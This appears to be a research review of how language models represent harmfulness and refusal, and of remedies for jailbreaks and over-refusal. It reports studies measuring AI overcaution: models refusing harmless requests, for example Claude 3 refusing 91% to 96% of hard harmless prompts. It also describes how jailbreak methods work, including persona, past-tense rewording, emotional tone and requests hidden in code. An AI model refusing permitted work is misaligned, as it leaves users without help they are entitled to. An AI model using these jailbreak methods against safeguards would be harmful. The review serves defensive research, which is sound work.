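| Harmless request refused | Harmless, answered | Harmful, refused |

Hidden states at the end of the request were grouped by whether the request was harmful, even when the model went on to make the wrong decision, while those at the end of the prompt were grouped by whether the model was about to refuse. If this is right, jailbreaks and over-refusal can both occur after a model has correctly distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between the harmfulness and refusal directions was only about 0.1.

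The clusters show only a correlation, so Zhao and colleagues also ran a steering test. They described a user's request to the model and asked it to answer "Certainly" or "No" to whether the request could cause harm. For harmless requests, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

The first result is strong evidence that the harmfulness direction does more than trigger refusals, since "Certainly" is the opposite of how a refusal would begin. The second result is weaker evidence. A reader of the researchers' forum post, *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, questioned whether answering "No" was a refusal in the usual sense. The researchers replied that the refusal direction mainly elicits words that mean refusal. The direction may therefore push the model towards "No" whether or not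 the model represents the request as harmful, so the answer doesn't show that the model still represents it as harmless.

The refusal signal was weak for jailbreaks overall, and the harmfulness signal remained strong for only some of them. The researchers used the harmfulness signal to build a detector, Latent Guard, which with Qwen2 correctly classified 75% of jailbreaks that used persuasion, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier. Some jailbreaks therefore seem to work even though the model internally represents the request as harmful.

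This suggests another version of the common-cause argument, in which the harmfulness signal depends on what a request asks for, while the refusal signal depends on surface cues. Rewording a harmful request could then weaken the refusal signal, and an alarming word in a harmless request could strengthen it. But this version holds only if the harmfulness signal does not also depend on wording.

### Do harm probes detect harm or wording?

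Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. The probes were over 98% accurate on new prompts from the same datasets. A simple classifier that only counted words and short phrases often did nearly as well.

The researchers then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of the prompts while keeping their grammar and length, so a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. In three models with 4 to 14 billion parameters, the probes correctly labelled only 8% to 37% of these prompts as harmless. When GPT-4o rephrased the harmless prompts, accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%. For Llama-3.1-8B and prompts from AdvBench, accuracy rose from 20.6% to 96.0%.

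This is close to a test of style, because the phrasing changed while the content stayed harmless. The results show that phrasing can lead a probe to classify harmless questions as harmful. They don't show that the models would have refused the questions about bread. The original and rephrased versions were also both in plain English, so the test didn't cover unusual styles.

The probes also flagged 40% to 80% of XSTest's harmless questions. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports a lower but still serious rate of false alarms. Its probes clearly beat a words-only method on prompts designed to defeat keyword matching, but they lost much of that advantage on an independent set, where they flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful.

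A probe's mistakes do not prove that a model lacks a better representation of harm, because the probe can rely on phrasing alone if phrasing separates harmful from harmless prompts in its training data. Zhao and colleagues' clusters are some evidence of a better representation, since harmless requests that the models refused were still closer to other harmless requests. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) reports that a harm signal rose through the layers for harmful prompts in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and that this pattern survived paraphrasing. But a paraphrase can keep the same register, so this result doesn't show that the signal would survive verse or dialect.

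### Do jailbreaks share a mechanism?

*HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured both signals for three kinds of successful jailbreak in Llama-3.1-8B and found similar patterns in Qwen-2.5-7B. The table compares the signals before the model began its reply.

| Type of prompt | Harmfulness signal | Refusal signal |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | Strong | Strong |
| Persona jailbreak | Strong | Weak |
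| Automatically reworded jailbreak | Weak | Strong |
| Request hidden in computer code | Weak | Weak |

These measurements suggest that jailbreaks can work in different ways. A persona leaves the harmfulness signal in place, which resembles the role-play study's finding that the signal dropped between the request and the reply. Rewording weakens the harmfulness signal itself, and a poem might too, but Chua and colleagues did not test verse.

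Reworded requests succeeded while activating the refusal direction, which conflicts with the paper's conclusion that successful attacks suppress it. The direction may not measure refusal well for reworded prompts, or something else may have overridden it. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) reports that jailbreak prompts generally reduce activity along the refusal direction, so the exception may also depend on the attack or the model.

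Chua and colleagues found that the harmfulness signal returned once the model was writing a harmful answer, and they interpret this as the model recognising what it is producing. But they calculated the direction for this later signal by comparing harmful answers with harmless ones, so harmful answers would probably score highly just because of the words they contain.

*What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (Kirch, Weisser and colleagues, 2025), a larger study, also points to several mechanisms. The researchers assembled 10,800 jailbreak attempts from 300 harmful requests and 35 attack methods. On five open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, they trained probes to predict from a prompt's hidden states whether the attempt would succeed. With equal numbers of successes and failures, the probes were about 70% to 80% accurate or better when trained on every attack method.

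The researchers then took the ten most successful methods and left each one out of training in turn. Accuracy on the omitted method was often below the 50% expected from guessing, and averaged under 70% for most models. They conclude that different attacks exploit different features of prompts. Mistral's Ministral 8B was an exception and did consistently better on new attacks.

The poor transfer could also arise because some methods worked far more often than others. In Llama-3.1-8B, the median method succeeded 4% of the time and the best one 40%. A probe could therefore predict success quite well by identifying the method, which wouldn't help with a method it had never seen. The poor transfer is compatible with several mechanisms but doesn't prove that they exist.

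Kirch and colleagues also used the probes to change hidden states, which made harmful answers more or less common. Changes based on non-linear probes had larger and more reliable effects than those based on linear ones. This is causal evidence that the probes detected something relevant to compliance, at least for the attacks in their training data. Causal results can depend on the model and method. In *Latent Safety Probes*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared interventions in four families of open models and found that the methods gave conflicting results under the paper's test of causality, even though one probe predicted Llama's behaviour very accurately.

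If jailbreaks have several mechanisms, over-refusal cannot share a single cause with all of them. It could still share a cause with one kind of jailbreak, such as those that remove alarming words. Kirch and colleagues used only harmful requests, so we can't test this with their data.

### Linking the two signals

HARC, short for Harmfulness-And-Refusal Coupling, is a training method based on Chua and colleagues' measurements. It trains a model so that harmful prompts activate both directions and harmless prompts activate neither. Let p₁ be the cosine between the harmfulness direction and the hidden state at the end of the request, and p₂ the cosine between the refusal direction and the hidden state just before the reply. The training penalties are

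Harmful prompt: max(0, m − p₁) + max(0, m − p₂)

Harmless prompt: max(0, p₁) + max(0, p₂)

The first penalty is zero when both cosines reach a chosen value m, and the second is zero when neither cosine is above zero. HARC applies similar penalties to the first 32 tokens of the answer, in case the harm becomes detectable only once the answer begins. It also trains the model on ordinary refusals and penalises changes to the model's answers to harmless prompts.

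The table shows average results for four jailbreak methods, along with refusals of harmless requests from two benchmarks, XSTest and CoCoNot. Fine-tuning used the same data as HARC, but preference training used different data.

| Model | Training | Jailbreaks answered | XSTest refused | CoCoNot refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Original | 43.0% | 10.9% | 7.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Fine-tuning | 15.7% | 23.9% | 27.5% |
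| Llama-3.1-8B | Preference training | 6.7% | 48.8% | 22.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | HARC | 9.2% | 3.5% | 8.1% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Original | 63.2% | 9.1% | 9.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Fine-tuning | 25.7% | 33.9% | 40.9% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Preference training | 32.4% | 16.5% | 15.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | HARC | 13.3% | 2.6% | 4.2% |

Fine-tuning and preference training reduced jailbreaks but increased false refusals. HARC reduced jailbreaks by more than three quarters in both models. It also reduced false refusals on every test except CoCoNot with Llama, where they rose slightly. A shift in the threshold for refusing could not produce this pattern, so HARC probably made the models better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

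HARC's results do not establish that the two errors had a common cause. HARC has one penalty for harmful prompts and another for harmless ones, and the two could correct separate faults. The comparison with fine-tuning also doesn't isolate the effect of linking the signals, because HARC's penalty for changing answers to harmless prompts could have prevented false refusals by itself.

HARC had less effect on requests hidden in code, whose success rate against Llama fell from 35.0% to 29.0% after training. Chua and colleagues explain that these prompts barely activate either direction, so the method has little signal to strengthen. With Llama-3.1-70B, the same attack's success rate fell from 68.8% to 24.2%, and the other three attacks almost never worked.

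Chua and colleagues applied the jailbreak methods only to harmful requests and tested harmless requests with ordinary questions, so their results don't show how HARC affects harmless requests in unusual forms. A model trained with HARC could do well on these tests and still refuse harmless prompts written like jailbreaks, as the model trained on WildJailbreak's one-sided data did.

### False refusals near the decision boundary

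Another account places both jailbreaks and false refusals near the boundary between prompts that a model treats as safe and those it treats as harmful. Pan, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs*, reduced the hidden states of several models to two dimensions and plotted them. Prompts from a test of over-refusal often lay between the harmful and harmless clusters. On this account, a false refusal occurs when a harmless prompt falls on the harmful side of the boundary, and a jailbreak occurs when a harmful prompt falls on the safe side.

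Pan and colleagues then selected harmless prompts by their position in this space. Llama-2-7B refused 61.3% of the selected English prompts, compared with 6.0% of those in the larger pool. The effect was much smaller in an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, where the rate rose from 1.6% to 2.1%. Position therefore helps predict refusal in some models, but the method partly guarantees this, because the researchers used prompts that several models had already refused to define the direction for selection.

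The boundary account describes the errors more than it explains them. In the simple model with a harm score and a threshold, both kinds of error are on the wrong side of the threshold by definition. Finding errors near the boundary doesn't show what moved them there. Pan and colleagues' dataset also contained no jailbreaks, so they tested only half of their account.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention*, report an even closer resemblance. They trained probes on 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, using three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The probes classified another 100 prompts, from an over-refusal benchmark, much as they classified harmful ones. The researchers conclude that the models cannot effectively tell over-refusal prompts from harmful ones.

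This appears to contradict Zhao and colleagues, who found that falsely refused requests were closer to harmless ones. The results probably differ because both boundary studies used the last token of the input, where Zhao and colleagues found that hidden states reflect the coming decision. Prompts that a model is about to refuse may have similar hidden states there even if the model distinguished them earlier. Both boundary studies are correlational, so they can't show whether the models mistook these requests for harmful ones or refused them for another reason.

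### Following a poem through the network

None of these studies measured the harmfulness and refusal signals for both harmful and harmless requests, each written in plain and unusual registers. The attention study of verse used only harmful requests, and the role-play study used only professional prose. All the evidence comes from open models, because the methods need access to hidden states, and most of it comes from models with fewer than 10 billion parameters.

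Researchers could measure the harmfulness and refusal signals for harmful and harmless requests, each written in both prose and verse. If verse removes signs of harm from harmful requests and adds them to harmless ones, the two groups' harmfulness signals should move closer together. If verse only shifts the refusal threshold, the refusal signal should fall by the same amount in both groups. If a model detects the harm in a poem but answers anyway, the harmfulness signal should stay strong while the refusal signal weakens.

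A harmfulness direction calculated from plain prompts might not measure harmfulness accurately in verse. A poem could then score low even though the model recognised the harm. Researchers could test this by adding the direction to the model's activations as it reads harmless poems, then asking it whether each request could cause harm. If the answers did not change, the direction would be a poor guide to how the model interprets verse.

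## Training remedies and their effect on both errors

Further training can reduce jailbreaks or false refusals either by changing how readily the model refuses or by improving its ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. To tell which has happened, researchers have to measure both error rates before and after training. They also need to test styles that were absent from the training data, since a remedy might reduce errors only in the style it was designed for.

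### Stricter models refuse more of everything

The best-known evidence of a trade-off comes from comparisons between models. For *OR-Bench*, Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) had Mixtral, an open model with few safety restrictions, write harmful prompts and turn them into harmless ones that a chat model might still refuse. Three other models voted on whether each new prompt was safe, and about 80,000 passed. About 1,000 of these, each refused by at least three leading models, make up a harder set, and a separate set contains 600 harmful prompts.

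Across 32 models, those that refused more harmful prompts also tended to refuse more of the hard harmless ones (rank correlation 0.89). The Claude 3 models were among the safest, but they refused 91% to 96% of the hard harmless prompts. The March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo refused 57.4% of them. The January 2024 version refused 12.7%, but it refused only 62% of the harmful prompts.

The researchers then gave that 2024 version a system prompt telling it to be helpful and safe. Refusals rose by about 35 percentage points for harmful prompts and 55 points for harmless ones. Calculated from these figures, d′ was about 1.4 both before and after, so the system prompt only moved the threshold.

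The hard set may exaggerate the correlation. Cui and colleagues estimated that up to about 1.8% of the prompts that passed the vote were actually harmful. That could be 1,400 of the 80,000, more than the whole hard set contains. Models are more likely to refuse harmful prompts, so choosing prompts that several models had refused could have put many harmful ones in the hard set.

The relationship was weaker in Jordan's newer tests, from August 2026. The rank correlation between the two refusal rates on JailbreakBench was 0.67, but the tests covered only six models, too few to rule out chance.

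### What a correlation between models leaves open

Even a perfect correlation would not mean that every remedy must increase one error to reduce the other. Suppose three models refuse 60%, 80% and 95% of harmful requests, and 5%, 10% and 20% of harmless ones. The rank correlation is 1, yet d′ rises from 1.9 to 2.1 to 2.5, so the strictest model is the best at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. A high correlation mainly reflects large differences in how readily models refuse. It also describes differences between models at one time, whereas a remedy changes a single model.

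Some newer models improved on one error without getting worse on the other. The GPT-4 models in OR-Bench refused 7% to 13% of the hard harmless prompts, about as many as the 2024 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, but they refused many more harmful ones. OpenAI (2024) reports a similar improvement over GPT-4o in its system card for o1, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers.

| Test | GPT-4o | o1 |
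|---|---|---|
| Difficult harmful requests answered unsafely | 28.7% | 8.0% |
| Harmless XSTest requests refused | 7.6% | 6.0% |
| Harmful requests with images answered unsafely | 1% | 4% |
| Harmless requests with images refused | 52% | 4% |

If every safe answer to a harmful request counts as a refusal, d′ rose from about 2.0 to 3.0 for text and from 2.3 to 3.5 for requests with images. For requests with images, o1's threshold also favoured answering more, which explains why it gave slightly more unsafe answers. The two models differ in many ways, so the figures don't isolate the effect of any one remedy.

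### Teaching a model to refuse questions about the past

Past-tense rewording is a simple case of a developer finding a gap in safety training and closing it. In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) used GPT-3.5 Turbo to turn 100 harmful requests into questions about what people did in the past. They tried each request up to 20 times and counted it as a success if any attempt produced a harmful answer. The attack success rate rose from 1% to 88% for GPT-4o, from 0% to 53% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 0% to 27% for Llama 3 8B. A single attempt succeeded 57% of the time on GPT-4o.

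The past-tense questions were in ordinary modern English, so a change much smaller than a switch to verse was enough to defeat refusal training. The future tense worked less well, with success rates of 61% on GPT-4o and 5% on Claude. The past-tense attack was also weaker for harassment, disinformation and sexual content. The researchers suggest that these requests still contain words that are enough to trigger a refusal, which fits the idea that models rely on surface cues.

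However, besides changing the tense, the rewording may turn a request for instructions or a finished text into a request for an explanation of how people did something. Jordan found that models almost always answer when a request for something usable becomes a request for an explanation. The 88% also depends on the judge, since GPT-4o's rate was 65% when Llama 3 judged the responses. Some of the apparent failures may therefore be reasonable answers to less dangerous questions.

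To close the gap, Andriushchenko and Flammarion fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 394 past-tense versions of 50 harmful requests, each paired with a refusal. They mixed these examples with ordinary conversations and tested the model on the other 50 requests. They varied only the number of ordinary conversations, keeping the number of refusal examples fixed.

| Refusals as a share of training data | Past-tense harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused |
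|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

With the 2% training mix, jailbreaks fell by 50 percentage points while false refusals rose by only 3. Above 5%, almost no jailbreaks remained, so increasing the percentage further only made the model refuse more harmless requests. The 2% mix contained about 19,000 ordinary conversations, compared with about 900 in the 30% mix. Much of the over-refusal therefore came from too few examples of normal answers, which a developer can easily add.

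The harmless requests in the false-refusal test covered the same topics as the harmful ones, but the researchers did not reword them as questions about the past. The test would therefore not reveal whether a model had learned to refuse past-tense questions in general, including those in history homework. It also can't show whether the model got better at telling harmful past-tense requests from harmless ones. The fine-tuning results cover only the tense used in training, so they don't show whether the remedy helps with other kinds of rewording.

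### Training on many attacks at once

A developer could instead train on many attacks and hope that the protection extends to new ones. In *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs*, Garcia-Gasulla, Tormos and colleagues (2025) used preference training to teach four Llama and Qwen models to prefer safe answers to prompts that had drawn unsafe ones. The training attacks included rewording requests in the past tense and distracting the model with poems. In tests with other attacks and other topics, attack success fell by 10% to 30%.

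The protection therefore extended to attack styles absent from training. But increasing the number of attack styles in the training data from one to twelve made little difference, and the amount of data mattered more. This is evidence against the idea that jailbreaks work mainly because safety training covers too few styles. Much of the protection seems to have come from repeating refusals in training, perhaps because this lowered the threshold for refusing every kind of prompt.

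The false refusal rates support this explanation for some models. Llama-3.1-70B became the safest of the four, but its refusal rate on harmless OR-Bench prompts rose to over 20% with about 4,000 training examples. The rates for the other three stayed fairly stable. With 50,000 examples, Llama-3.1-8B refused up to 35% of the full harmless set and 70% of the hard one. Qwen-2.5-72B showed no such rise even with 100,000 examples, so its gains may reflect a better ability to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones.

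OR-Bench's harmless prompts are written in a plain style, so they would not show whether these models had learned to refuse anything that looked like an attack. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues also advise against mixing harmless requests into the training data. WildJailbreak's results suggest the opposite, because leaving out harmless examples increased false refusals and made the model worse at resisting other jailbreaks.

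### Separating look-alikes before teaching refusal

Lu and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation of why refusals spread to harmless requests. When a model learns to refuse a prompt x, the change in its probability of refusing another prompt x′ is roughly

ΔP(refusal | x′) ∝ K(x′, x)

K measures how much changing the model's parameters to alter its response to one prompt would also alter its response to another. K was high between harmful prompts and harmless look-alikes, such as a question about eliminating jobs at a company, and stayed high throughout ordinary safety training. Even for a request to describe a hurricane, the probability of refusal reached about 10% during training.

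Their remedy, *contrastive refinement*, is applied before the model learns to refuse. They take 250 harmless prompts from XSTest and 500 harmful prompts, and record the hidden states at a middle layer of the network. They then train the model to make hidden states more alike for prompts of the same kind and less alike for prompts of different kinds, while keeping the later layers fixed. They prove that, under certain assumptions, this lowers an upper limit on K. Ordinary refusal training follows, and its effects should spread less to the look-alikes.

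Lu and colleagues report that the method reduced over-refusal while preserving the safety gains, with little loss of general ability. This would mean the model got better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Their XSTest results are weak evidence because the same prompts were used in training. The other over-refusal benchmarks, such as CoCoNot, are a fairer test.

The method is less clearly a defence against jailbreaks. According to the formula, a model will refuse an unfamiliar harmful prompt only if K is high between that prompt and the harmful prompts in its training. The contrastive stage uses only ordinary harmful prompts, and a harmful poem might be too different from them for the model to refuse it. For the same reason, refusals should rarely spread to harmless poems.

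### Explaining the harm without a stock refusal

Kim and Kim tested whether the wording of the training answers causes false refusals. A typical answer begins with a stock refusal and then gives a reason, such as that counterfeiting money is illegal. They removed either the refusal or the reason from 256 safety examples, mixed these with 1,024 ordinary instructions, and used the mixture to fine-tune several base models that had no earlier safety training.

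The table compares models trained on the full answers with models trained on rationales alone. Refusals on XSTest include partial and overly cautious answers. The last column is an average over four benchmarks.

| Model | Training answers | AdvBench requests answered | MaliciousInstruct requests answered | Harmless XSTest requests refused | Jailbreak benchmarks answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
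| Llama-3.1-8B | Statement and rationale | 2% | 2% | 61% | 21% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Rationale only | 2% | 6% | 29% | 20% |
| Mistral-7B | Statement and rationale | 1% | 0% | 51% | 16% |
| Mistral-7B | Rationale only | 4% | 6% | 25% | 15% |

False refusals fell by about half in both models. In Llama, d′ calculated from AdvBench and XSTest rose from 1.8 to 2.6, so discrimination improved. In Mistral, it rose only from 2.3 to 2.4, because the model also answered more plain harmful requests. Removing the statement probably improved discrimination somewhat in Mistral too. The Mistral result looks like a threshold shift towards answering, but such a shift alone should also have produced more harmful answers on the jailbreak benchmarks, and those rates hardly changed.

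Adding a rationale helped only when it came before the refusal statement. Llama refused 52% of the XSTest requests when it was trained on refusal statements alone, 61% when a rationale followed the statement, and 40% when the statement came at the end of the answer. Learning to begin with the same few words seems to be the main cause of the over-refusal, perhaps because the model can produce those words without identifying what is wrong with the request.

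The content of the rationale still mattered. Llama refused 20% of the XSTest requests when its training rationales named the harmful action, compared with 34% when they referred only to "this kind of behavior" or similar. Models trained on the specific rationales also answered harmful requests slightly more often.

On WildJailbreak, one of the four jailbreak benchmarks, the rate of harmful answers fell from 19% to 17% for Llama and stayed at 16% for Mistral. The method therefore did not make the models more likely to answer disguised harmful requests that were absent from the fine-tuning data. The two tests of false refusals, XSTest and OKTest, do not cover harmless requests in unusual forms.

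### Reasoning about a written policy

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) gives two reasons why models both comply with jailbreaks and refuse harmless requests. Models must respond without time to reason about difficult cases, and they must infer the safety rules from large numbers of labelled examples instead of reading the rules. The second reason is close to the argument about surface cues, because a model that infers a rule from examples may infer the wrong one. But neither reason gives style a special role.

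OpenAI's remedy begins with a reasoning model trained only to be helpful. The company puts the relevant safety policy in the system prompt and has the model write its reasoning and an answer. It then removes the policy and fine-tunes the model on the prompt, reasoning and answer, so that the model learns to recall the policy by itself. Finally, it trains the model with reinforcement learning, using a reward model that has access to the policy.

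OpenAI reports that o1, which was trained this way, did better than GPT-4o on both jailbreaks and XSTest, and that the training generalised well to unfamiliar situations. In a published example, o1 decoded a request written in a simple cipher, identified it as an attempt to get around the policy, and refused. The system card's figures also suggest that o1 is better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones.

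Past-tense questions are an independent test of that generalisation. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that these questions raised the attack success rate from 2% to 78% on o1-preview, an early version of o1, and from 3% to 84% on the smaller o1-mini. In the summaries of their reasoning, the models often identified the possible harm but misjudged whether to help, answering because the question was about history. Their answers were often less specific than those of other models, and a Llama 3 judge counted only 50% as successes for each model.

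Other methods that train models to reason about safety have raised false refusals in some cases and lowered them in others, evidently depending on the examples the models learn from. *STAR-S* (2026) compares several of these methods on a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. Before any extra training, the model refused an average of 12.9% of the harmless requests in OKTest and XSTest. The average was 7.3% after training with SafeChain, 11.6% with STAR-S's own method and 21.7% with RealSafe-R1.

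### Judging the answer instead of the request

OpenAI also used deliberative alignment for o3, the model that answered one wording of a question about pyrotechnics and refused another. Small changes in wording could still reverse the model's decision even though it reasoned about a policy. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to training that focuses on the user's apparent intent. Their alternative, *safe completions*, rewards answers for being both safe and helpful.

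They compared the two approaches in two models that differed only in their safety training, using about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users. The model trained on safe completions was safer on *dual-use* requests, which could serve a legitimate or harmful purpose, and about equally safe on others. In a separate comparison, human raters judged the safe-completion model's answers safe 90% of the time, against 87% for the model trained to refuse. The raters found the safe-completion model's answers more helpful in 53% of cases and less helpful in 30%.

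GPT-5 also gave safe answers more often than o3, by 9 percentage points on dual-use requests and 10 points on malicious ones. Among GPT-5's unsafe answers to prompts related to biological weapons, 14.7% posed moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. The two models differ in more than their safety training.

These results are better than a trade-off between safety and helpfulness, because a threshold shift would not improve both. It is less clear that they show a reduction in over-refusal, because Yuan and colleagues scored helpfulness from 1 to 4 instead of reporting a false refusal rate. A flat refusal scores 1, while a refusal with useful alternatives can score 3. The largest gain, more than one point, was on malicious requests, where some form of refusal is usually correct. The gain was small on clearly harmless requests, where false refusals would appear.

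The approach also changes what counts as an error. GPT-5 declined to give the electrical specifications requested in the pyrotechnics question and referred the user to professional standards and manufacturers' data. A licensed technician might call that a false refusal, but it is the right answer under the new policy.

Safe completions could make a model less sensitive to style because they shift attention from the request to the answer, and an answer's danger doesn't depend on how the question is worded. This benefit is plausible but lacks direct evidence, since the evaluation used real users' prompts and did not compare registers.

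### Drafting an answer and then checking it

*Answer-Then-Check* applies the same idea within the model's reasoning. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoned Safety Alignment*, argue that a jailbreak can hide the harm in a request, but that the harm becomes obvious once the model starts to answer. They train the model to summarise the answer it would give, check the summary against a safety policy, and then answer or refuse. The user sees only the final reply.

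The training data contain about 80,000 examples, mostly from WildJailbreak, and cover the same four cells. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B on harmful requests, both in plain form and under seven kinds of attack. It also shows the false refusal rate, averaged over XSTest, OKTest and WildJailbreak's harmless jailbreak-like prompts.

| Additional training | Harmful requests answered unsafely | Harmless requests refused | d′ |
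|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.9% | 6.7% | 1.5 |
| WildJailbreak with ordinary answers | 28.3% | 7.7% | 2.0 |
| STAIR-DPO, a rival reasoning method | 18.0% | 23.0% | 1.7 |
| Answer-Then-Check, fine-tuning | 9.5% | 5.0% | 3.0 |
| Answer-Then-Check, reinforcement learning | 0.7% | 3.2% | 4.3 |

STAIR-DPO mostly shifted the threshold for refusing, while both versions of Answer-Then-Check made the model much better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones. The judge, Llama Guard, also supplied rewards during reinforcement learning, so the 0.7% could be partly circular. But two other judges gave the same model average safety scores of at least 98%, so this circularity is unlikely to explain much of the improvement.

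The gains extended to attacks not in the training data. One of these, TAP, searches for wording that works against a particular model. It drew unsafe answers 57.5% of the time before training, 15.0% after fine-tuning and 0.3% after reinforcement learning. The benefit came partly from the Answer-Then-Check format itself, since a model trained only on WildJailbreak prompts with answers in that format resisted several attacks better than one trained on WildJailbreak's ordinary answers.

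Answer-Then-Check's advantage over deliberative alignment is less clear. Cao and colleagues built their own version of OpenAI's method and tested it on two attacks. Their version gave unsafe answers 10.0% of the time, compared with 6.7% for fine-tuned Answer-Then-Check, and refused 7.6% of harmless requests, compared with 7.1%. OpenAI's original might do better or worse. Answer-Then-Check also lowered Llama's average score on tests of mathematics, coding and general knowledge, from 61.9% to 59.8% after fine-tuning and to 57.6% after reinforcement learning.

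If the model understands a harmful poem well enough to answer it, its summary should state the harm more plainly than the poem does. The method could therefore work on verse and archaic prose, but none of the seven attacks is built around either. The evidence for HARC also lacks such attacks.

The fine-tuned Answer-Then-Check model refused 0.8% of the harmless jailbreak-like prompts. After reinforcement learning, it refused about 4% of them, even though its refusals of XSTest's harmless questions fell from 2.8% to 0.8%. This version, the safest model, had become better at handling alarming words but slightly more likely to refuse harmless prompts that looked like attacks.

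## Classifiers, rewriting and steering at run time

A developer can also defend a model while it handles a request, without changing its training. The defence may rewrite the prompt, change the model's hidden states, or use a separate classifier to block the exchange.

### Restating requests in neutral prose

Rewriting tests the stylistic explanation directly. If unusual style causes both jailbreaks and over-refusal, restating every request in plain prose should reduce both. At best, the error rates would fall to those the model already has on plain requests, so rewriting would not help with harmless questions that are already plain but contain alarming words.

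Panda and Rai (2025), in *Say It Differently*, tried this with emotional tone. They rewrote 512 harmful requests from three collections in eleven tones, including fearful, curious, flattering and threatening. Some versions used fixed templates, and GPT-4.1 wrote others more naturally. As a defence, they had GPT-4.1 restate the emotional prompts in a neutral style before passing them to the target model. The table shows attack success rates averaged over the 16 models they tested.

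| Collection | Original request | Emotional version by GPT-4.1 | After neutralising |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiJail | 4.9% | 28.8% | 7.6% |
| JailbreakHub | 32.1% | 48.7% | 5.7% |
| HarmBench | 10.4% | 36.1% | 11.0% |

Much of the apparent effect of tone comes from the number of attempts. The rates for emotional versions are well above those for any single tone, so the study seems to have counted a request as a success if any of its eleven versions worked, while the original wording had only one attempt. On HarmBench, success rates for individual tones ranged from 2.3% (passive-aggressive) to 13.8% (curious) and averaged 7.4%, below the 10.4% for the original requests. Curious, fearful and compassionate tones made harmful answers slightly more common, while angry, scolding and threatening ones made them less common. A fairer baseline would be eleven neutral paraphrases of each request.

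Tone can also change what a request means. A fearful or compassionate message may imply a reason for asking, such as protecting a relative, which a model might reasonably consider.

Panda and Rai treat the drop after neutralising as causal evidence that style, rather than incidental paraphrasing, produces many of the jailbreaks. The HarmBench results fit this, because the success rate returned almost exactly to its starting point. The JailbreakHub results don't fit, because the neutral versions succeeded far less often than the originals, to which nobody had added a tone. GPT-4.1 must therefore have removed something besides tone. It may have dropped details, or refused to restate some requests and produced something harmless instead.

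The experiment included no harmless requests, so it covers only half of the prediction. No published study of a rewriting defence appears to report false refusals before and after the defence removes an unusual style. A simple experiment would be to send harmless poems to a model, both as written and rewritten into plain prose, and compare the refusal rates. If the rates were the same, verse would not be causing false refusals.

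Even a successful rewriter would have drawbacks. Someone who wants comments on a sonnet needs the model to see the sonnet. Fear or despair in a message about health may be the most important thing in it, and a neutral version could hide a crisis. A rewriter can also misread a dialect or take a figure of speech literally, which could add an alarming word to a harmless request.

### Steering towards fewer refusals

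Adding a refusal direction to a model's hidden states makes it refuse more requests of every kind. Steering can also make an overcautious model answer more. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff*, Goyal and Daumé tested five methods of doing this on four open models with 2 to 8 billion parameters.

Four of the methods add a vector to the model's hidden states. One computes the vector as a difference of means, another takes it from the weights of a linear probe, and the other two optimise it directly. To preserve safety, the researchers included harmful requests paired with refusals in the examples used to learn the vector.

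The remaining method, *partial orthogonalisation*, calculates one direction for false refusals and another for correct refusals. It removes the part of the first direction that overlaps with the second, then removes the remainder from the model's hidden states. In principle, this should reduce false refusals without affecting correct ones. The table shows its results, with each cell giving the rate before and after steering. PHTest, like OR-Bench, contains harmless requests that sound harmful.

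| Model | PHTest refused | Hard OR-Bench refused | Plain harmful requests answered unsafely | Jailbreaks answered unsafely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16%, 7% | 57%, 0% | 3%, 6% | 45%, 70% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16%, 9% | 48%, 13% | 12%, 7% | 40%, 52% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 32%, 4% | 36%, 8% | 5%, 4% | 8%, 17% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 37%, 28% | 65%, 45% | 8%, 4% | 40%, 50% |

With steering, false refusals fell in all four models, and three of them also became slightly safer on plain harmful requests. But all four gave more unsafe answers when the researchers put jailbreak prompts collected from the internet in front of the harmful requests (last column). Unsafe answers to jailbreaks rose in all 20 combinations of method and model, by 5 to 30 percentage points.

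The plain test can miss this loss of safety because models refuse most plain harmful requests by a wide margin. When the difference-of-means method was applied to Llama-3.1-8B, the share of plain harmful requests handled safely fell from 97% to 93%. In the simple model with a harm score and a threshold, that is a shift of about 0.4 standard deviations. The drop in false refusals on PHTest, from 16% to 8%, implies a shift of the same size. Jailbreak prompts started much closer to the threshold, with 55% handled safely, so the same shift would lower their share by about 16 points instead of 4.

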